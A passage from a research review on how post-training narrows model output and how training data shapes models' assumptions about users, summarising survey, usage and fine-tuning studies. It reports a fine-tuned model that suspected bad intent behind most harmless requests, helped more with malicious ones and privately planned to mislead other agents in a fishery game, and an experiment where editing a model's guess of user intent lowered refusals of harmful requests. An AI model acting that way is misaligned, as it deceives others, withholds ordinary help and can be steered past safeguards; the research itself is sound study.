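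Another difficulty is that much of the narrowing may happen before preference training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two older 7-billion-parameter model families through their training and measured how predictable their stories were to a base model from the other family. The stories became 7–9% less surprising per token in one family and 24–25% less in the other, and almost all of the change came in the earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning. When the same models judged other stories, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point, although with only ten prompts, the data can't exclude growth of about five points on the most unequal pairs. In these families at least, training on a model's judgements wouldn't obviously make the narrowing worse. The experiment didn't test the taste of human raters, which is the subject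 of Zhang and colleagues' theory.

Much of the lost variety can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five replies with a probability for each, instead of a single reply, and creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss can't be addressed at the time of use alone, but they tested a different change, switching off the model's reasoning. Choosing among several sets of names also worked, which suggests that the alternatives survive training but the usual way of asking doesn't bring them out.

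### Models that are too diverse

Less varied output can be better than more varied output. Karouzos and colleagues found that the fully trained versions of Olmo 3 wrote far less varied stories than the base model, but an automated judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

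Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore compare a model's variety with that of the people it is meant to imitate. They divide the chance that two of the model's answers to a question match by the chance that two people's answers match. If people split evenly between two answers and the model splits 90% to 10%, the ratio is 0.82/0.5, or 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and one below 1 means they vary too much.

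They tested four small chat models on three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a person with a given demographic profile. Three models gave answers that were too narrow, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth model's ratio was close to 1. They also gave the models programming problems and measured how similar the programs were in structure. The two Gemma models' programs were too narrow, but the two Qwen models' programs were more varied than those of human programmers. Post-training therefore doesn't push every model in the same direction on every task.

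Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on real human answers. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. On the programming problems, all four models' ratios moved closer to 1, whether they started above or below it. The researchers also prove that the gap between the two matching chances can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's, so a model that fits the human data well enough must also have about the right variety. But small amounts of data could make the ratio worse, and for the survey model that began near 1, it rose as high as 2.2 early in fine-tuning before recovering. The method also needs a sample of what people write, and for a request as open as "Write a story", a developer would first have to decide whose stories to collect.

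## What models learn to assume about their users

A chatbot's reply depends partly on what kind of person the model assumes the user is. That assumption may not match the people who use the chatbot, or even the people whose conversations are in its training data. Sampling weights change who appears in the training data, so they could skew the assumption even when the developer has accurate statistics about its users.

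### Who uses ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, sampled from ChatGPT's consumer accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025. The sample excludes users who were logged out, gave an age under 18 or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Because of the last exclusion, the sample is probably a better guide to the conversations OpenAI can train on than to everything people type into ChatGPT.

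In June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of use. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. People use other chatbots differently, and Chatterji and colleagues cite a study in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

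ChatGPT's users have also changed. In the first few months after its launch, about 80% of active users had typically masculine first names, but by June 2025 only 48% did. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users with typically feminine names had become the majority. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion users and that those over 35 were sending a growing share of messages in almost every country. A model trained on logs from ChatGPT's first year would therefore learn from a population that differs from its current users.

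The usage statistics in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) exclude business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use.

### Whose conversations are in public collections

Outside researchers rely on public collections of conversations, which are gathered in different ways. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) gathered conversations from visitors to its researchers' own chatbot website. ShareGPT contains chats that users chose to make public.

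Each method of collecting conversations attracts particular people and requests. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that WildChat's free access may encourage people to use it for sensitive or disallowed tasks. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites evidence that heavy users make up a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, compared 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia with OpenAI's global figures.

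| Type of use | OpenAI, global | WildChat, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 37.3% | 61.1% |
| Asks the chatbot to produce something | 39.8% | 74.8% |
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | 14.7% |
| Writing | 28.1% | 33.2% |
| Self-expression | 7.5% | 16.7% |

By the upsampling formula, replacing OpenAI's mix with this one would be like giving self-expression messages a sampling weight of about 2.5 and requests for practical guidance a weight of about 0.4. Selection is only one possible reason for the gaps. Other possible reasons are that Australians may use ChatGPT differently from other people and that Ma and colleagues count academic and general productivity tasks as work.

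Some of the self-expression may not come from people having conversations. Its share was below 10% for most of 2023 and 2024, then climbed to 60% in June 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large spikes of automated use late in the WildChat data, with many prompts built from identical templates, so it discarded everything from September 2024 onwards. The rise falls entirely within the discarded period. Ma and colleagues' category also includes greetings and chitchat, which averaged 1.05 turns per conversation.

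In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 crowd workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, so the workers did not choose which of their 202,590 conversations to share. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country. Conversations in which users mainly expressed views or feelings grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more, compared with 11% of messages in the 2025 OpenAI study. The donors were mostly young, digitally skilled online workers, so these figures still don't represent whole countries.

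Estimates of technical use vary just as much. Programming made up 6.1% of the Australian WildChat conversations, while *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) put coding at 19.9% of requests in ShareGPT, nearly five times coding's share in OpenAI's sample. A model trained on ShareGPT would learn mostly from early users who thought a chat was worth sharing.

### How weighting could distort a model's picture of users

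One way models learn these assumptions is by learning to predict users' messages. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 conversations in the log involve distress. If a new user mentions sleeping badly, which distressed users do twice as often as others, a model that has learned from an even sample should put the chance of distress at 2%. If the developer sampled the distressed conversations twenty times as often as the rest, the model should put it at 29%. For a sign that is a thousand times as common among distressed users as among others, the two estimates are 91% and 99.5%. The sampling weight therefore matters most when the model has little evidence about the user.

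This happens only if training includes predicting what users write, as it does when chat logs are part of the pretraining text. When supervised fine-tuning trains only on replies, weighting some prompts more heavily than others doesn't change what a sufficiently capable model learns.

Models can also learn about users from text that describes them, such as usage reports, news stories and accounts of fraud. Unusual behaviour attracts more coverage than ordinary requests for help with an email, so even a uniform sample of these documents could make misuse seem common.

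Rewards can also teach a model to recognise certain users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Uneven response rates could add to this. But the experiments measured how the models treated susceptible users, not how common the models assumed such users to be.

Text that describes users is the only one of these routes with a direct test of what models assume about users in general, which Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) reported in *Social Priors*. No study appears to have varied the sampling of user logs and then measured the resulting assumptions about users.

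### Training on descriptions of users

Kumar and colleagues started from 1,625 realistic uses of AI, such as a researcher asking for a literature review. A language model then wrote four versions of a set of news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other documents about these uses. The versions described the same tasks but gave users different motives: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or just completing the task. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each version, using about 11 million words per copy and repeating each run three times.

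The models came to endorse the description they had been trained on. To see whether this affected their decisions, the team had them play a trust game. The model starts with $10 and can send some of it to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return part of it. The table shows the average amount sent after the model had seen a record of ten past exchanges. In the "random device" rows, a device with the same record decided how much to return.

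| Other player's record | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device, generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person, exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The model trained on exploitative users was especially cautious with people who use AI assistants, even those with a generous record. It also sent far more to a device than to a person with the same exploitative record, so the likely return alone doesn't explain how much it sent.

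Not all the results fit this contrast. With no record of earlier exchanges, both trained models sent more to strangers than the original Qwen did, so training on exploitative users made the model less trusting only compared with training on helpful ones. The model trained on helpful users sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.3 after ten, which is hard to defend as good judgement. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of Olmo, training on exploitative users did reduce the amount sent to a stranger, from $2.3 to $1.1.

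The effect on ordinary requests was larger. The model trained on exploitative users assumed bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. When a request could have a good or bad purpose, it was equally suspicious whether the user's earlier requests suggested good or bad intentions. It gave slightly less help with harmless requests than the original model, but more help with malicious ones. It was the least sycophantic model on 300 requests for advice, although it more often assumed that users wanted validation.

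### Distrust or imitation

The model's greater willingness to help with malicious requests suggests that it had learned more than distrust, as do results from a simulated fishery. Five AI agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tons. If each takes 10 tons, the stock recovers fully. Groups made up of the original model always lasted the full 12 months. When one agent came from the model trained on exploitative users, none of 15 groups lasted that long, and they averaged 3.7 months. When one agent came from a model trained on helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months.

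An agent that expects others to overfish has a reason to take more before they do. But in the first month of every run, the agent trained on exploitative users also wrote private plans to mislead the others. In one run, it planned to pass off an excessive catch as a minor oversight. The agent seems to be imitating the people in the documents more than protecting itself against them, but the fishery results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

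Kumar and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. They wrote another set of documents that kept the exploitative users but left out nearly all descriptions of how the assistant behaved. The model trained on these documents still endorsed the dark view of users and still caused the fishery to collapse. By contrast, a model trained on Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI endorsed the dark view only 7.8% of the time, and 5 of 15 fishing groups survived with it as a member. Documents about misfortunes that were nobody's fault didn't make models suspicious of users, so negative text alone wasn't the cause.

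The team mixed the exploitative documents with ordinary web text in different proportions. When the documents made up 1% of the training text, models endorsed the dark view 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. Models sent a stranger $4.38 on average at a 1% share and $3.51 at 100%, so increasing the share a hundredfold had a fairly small further effect on behaviour.

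It is less surprising that so few added documents had an effect if web text seldom discusses the motives of AI users, because those documents would then be almost the only ones on the subject, like the decisive 2% of examples in the experiment by Baines and colleagues. In real training data, many other accounts of users would dilute their effect. The experiment on user descriptions also used finished chat models, fine-tuned on deliberately one-sided descriptions, and involved no human users. It is good evidence that descriptions of users can change a model's assumptions, but it can't show how much existing reports have done so.

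### Reading and editing the model's guess

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the guesses that a model forms about the user during a conversation. It covers 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and whether the user means harm. The researchers used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and about 58,000 prompts and conversations from WildChat and a collection of attempts to get around safety rules.

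Their method has four steps:

1. After a conversation, ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives each answer.
2. Compress the model's internal activity at the end of the conversation into a list of 128 numbers.
3. Insert those numbers into a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation, and ask it the same questions.
4. Adjust the compression and insertion steps until the second copy's probabilities match the first's. The models' own parameters stay fixed.

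Since the second copy sees none of the conversation, the 128 numbers must contain whatever it needs to answer. Holmov and colleagues could then read the guess from the numbers, or change the numbers and test the effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing them changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a similar edit to the full internal activity and 13% for a random one. However, the edits also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so they weren't precise.

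When Holmov and colleagues edited Llama's guess about the user's intent, shifting it from adversarial towards benign, the model refused 62% of a fixed set of harmful requests, down from 98%. Editing its guess about the user's gender had no more effect than a random change. This is good evidence that refusal depends partly on whether the user seems benign or adversarial. A sampling weight that skewed the guess about intent could therefore affect safety without changing any example of a refusal.

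Averaged over conversations, the numbers corresponded to a user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. The result for gender contrasts with OpenAI's finding that most ChatGPT users it could classify have typically feminine names. But confidence was high only for benign intent, and the question about gender had no "don't know" option, so a slight lean towards "male" would be enough to produce that result. Holmov and colleagues say that WildChat probably shaped the average, so it could reflect WildChat's users, whose demographics are largely unknown, as much as any assumption the models learned in training.

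### Stereotyped cues

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested how a user's interests affect these guesses. They built 14,000 simulated conversations covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. In each, the user gave an introduction, then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six more rounds. Only some introductions stated the user's group. The topics were either neutral or stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian users and beer with men.

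Neplenbroek and colleagues measured guesses about users' demographic groups in three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained classifiers on the models' internal activity, and also checked which group each model assigned the highest probability when completing a sentence about the user. When users hadn't stated their group, stereotyped topics shifted all three models' guesses, especially about gender and race. Guesses about gender shifted even when the stereotype contradicted what the user had said. For example, Gemma guessed that a man who discussed clothing design was a woman. The researchers could largely correct such errors by shifting the model's internal activity towards the stated group.

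These cues may work differently in real conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained classifiers on prompts that stated the user's attributes outright, much as Neplenbroek and colleagues did. The classifiers scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts. On natural conversations, they scored only 0.39 to 0.43 at recovering the models' own multiple-choice answers, while classifiers trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. The stereotype effect is probably real, because the sentence-completion test doesn't depend on a classifier, but its size in ordinary use is uncertain.

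A model's guesses about its users don't show that its training data was sampled unevenly. If women write about clothing design more often than men in an even sample of text, a model will learn the association without any weighting. To test whether sampling affects these guesses, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on differently weighted versions of one conversation log, then compare the copies' guesses about new users. They could do this once with training on the users' messages and once with training on the replies alone.

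### Knowing a population without being able to imitate it

A model can describe a population accurately and still fail to reproduce its variety. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the percentages affected its answer, but it always gave the likelier one. It gave 70% and 30% when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply.

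This matters because researchers increasingly replace survey respondents with models that answer from demographic profiles, like those Skobelev and colleagues used in their tests. Jang and colleagues tried this with 100 opinion questions and 100 personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and political party. They ran a sample of the persona–question pairs 50 times each, and 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time. Real people who share those six characteristics often disagree with each other, even though each person might answer consistently.

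The results simulated with personas differed from the real survey by a total variation distance of 0.46, so 46% of the answers would have to change for the two to match. Asking the model once to estimate the whole distribution, without personas, reduced the distance to 0.22. This single estimate was still more accurate when the personas were chosen to match the actual respondents. Varying the order of the options and the wording of the questions reduced the persona method's error by 21%.

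Post-training seems to cause much of the problem. On five artificial distributions, the average distance from the target was about 0.2 for the pretrained versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. In OLMo 2, this distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.44 after the final stage. Further pretraining on code didn't increase the distance for Qwen. Instruction data usually pair each prompt with one good reply, which may teach a model to settle on a single answer.

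Asking a model to describe a population is more accurate than having it simulate people one by one, but the description may still be wrong. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models to estimate how travellers would choose among 300 US airports, and asked similar questions about restaurants and products. Each model's most popular choices soon stabilised when the team repeated the question, but different models gave very different distributions, so a stable answer from one model is weak evidence about real people. Llama models of different sizes disagreed by more than any shift caused by changing the traveller's description or other details of the prompt.

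The same problem affects developers who use chatbots to play users in training or testing. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 30% of the people who ask a certain question are distressed. If a developer asks it to play a typical user 1,000 times, hardly any of those users may be distressed. The developer can correct the proportions by using a random-number generator to choose each user's type before the model plays the part. Simulated users of the same type may still be too alike, and fixing that probably requires training on real people's answers, as Skobelev and colleagues did.
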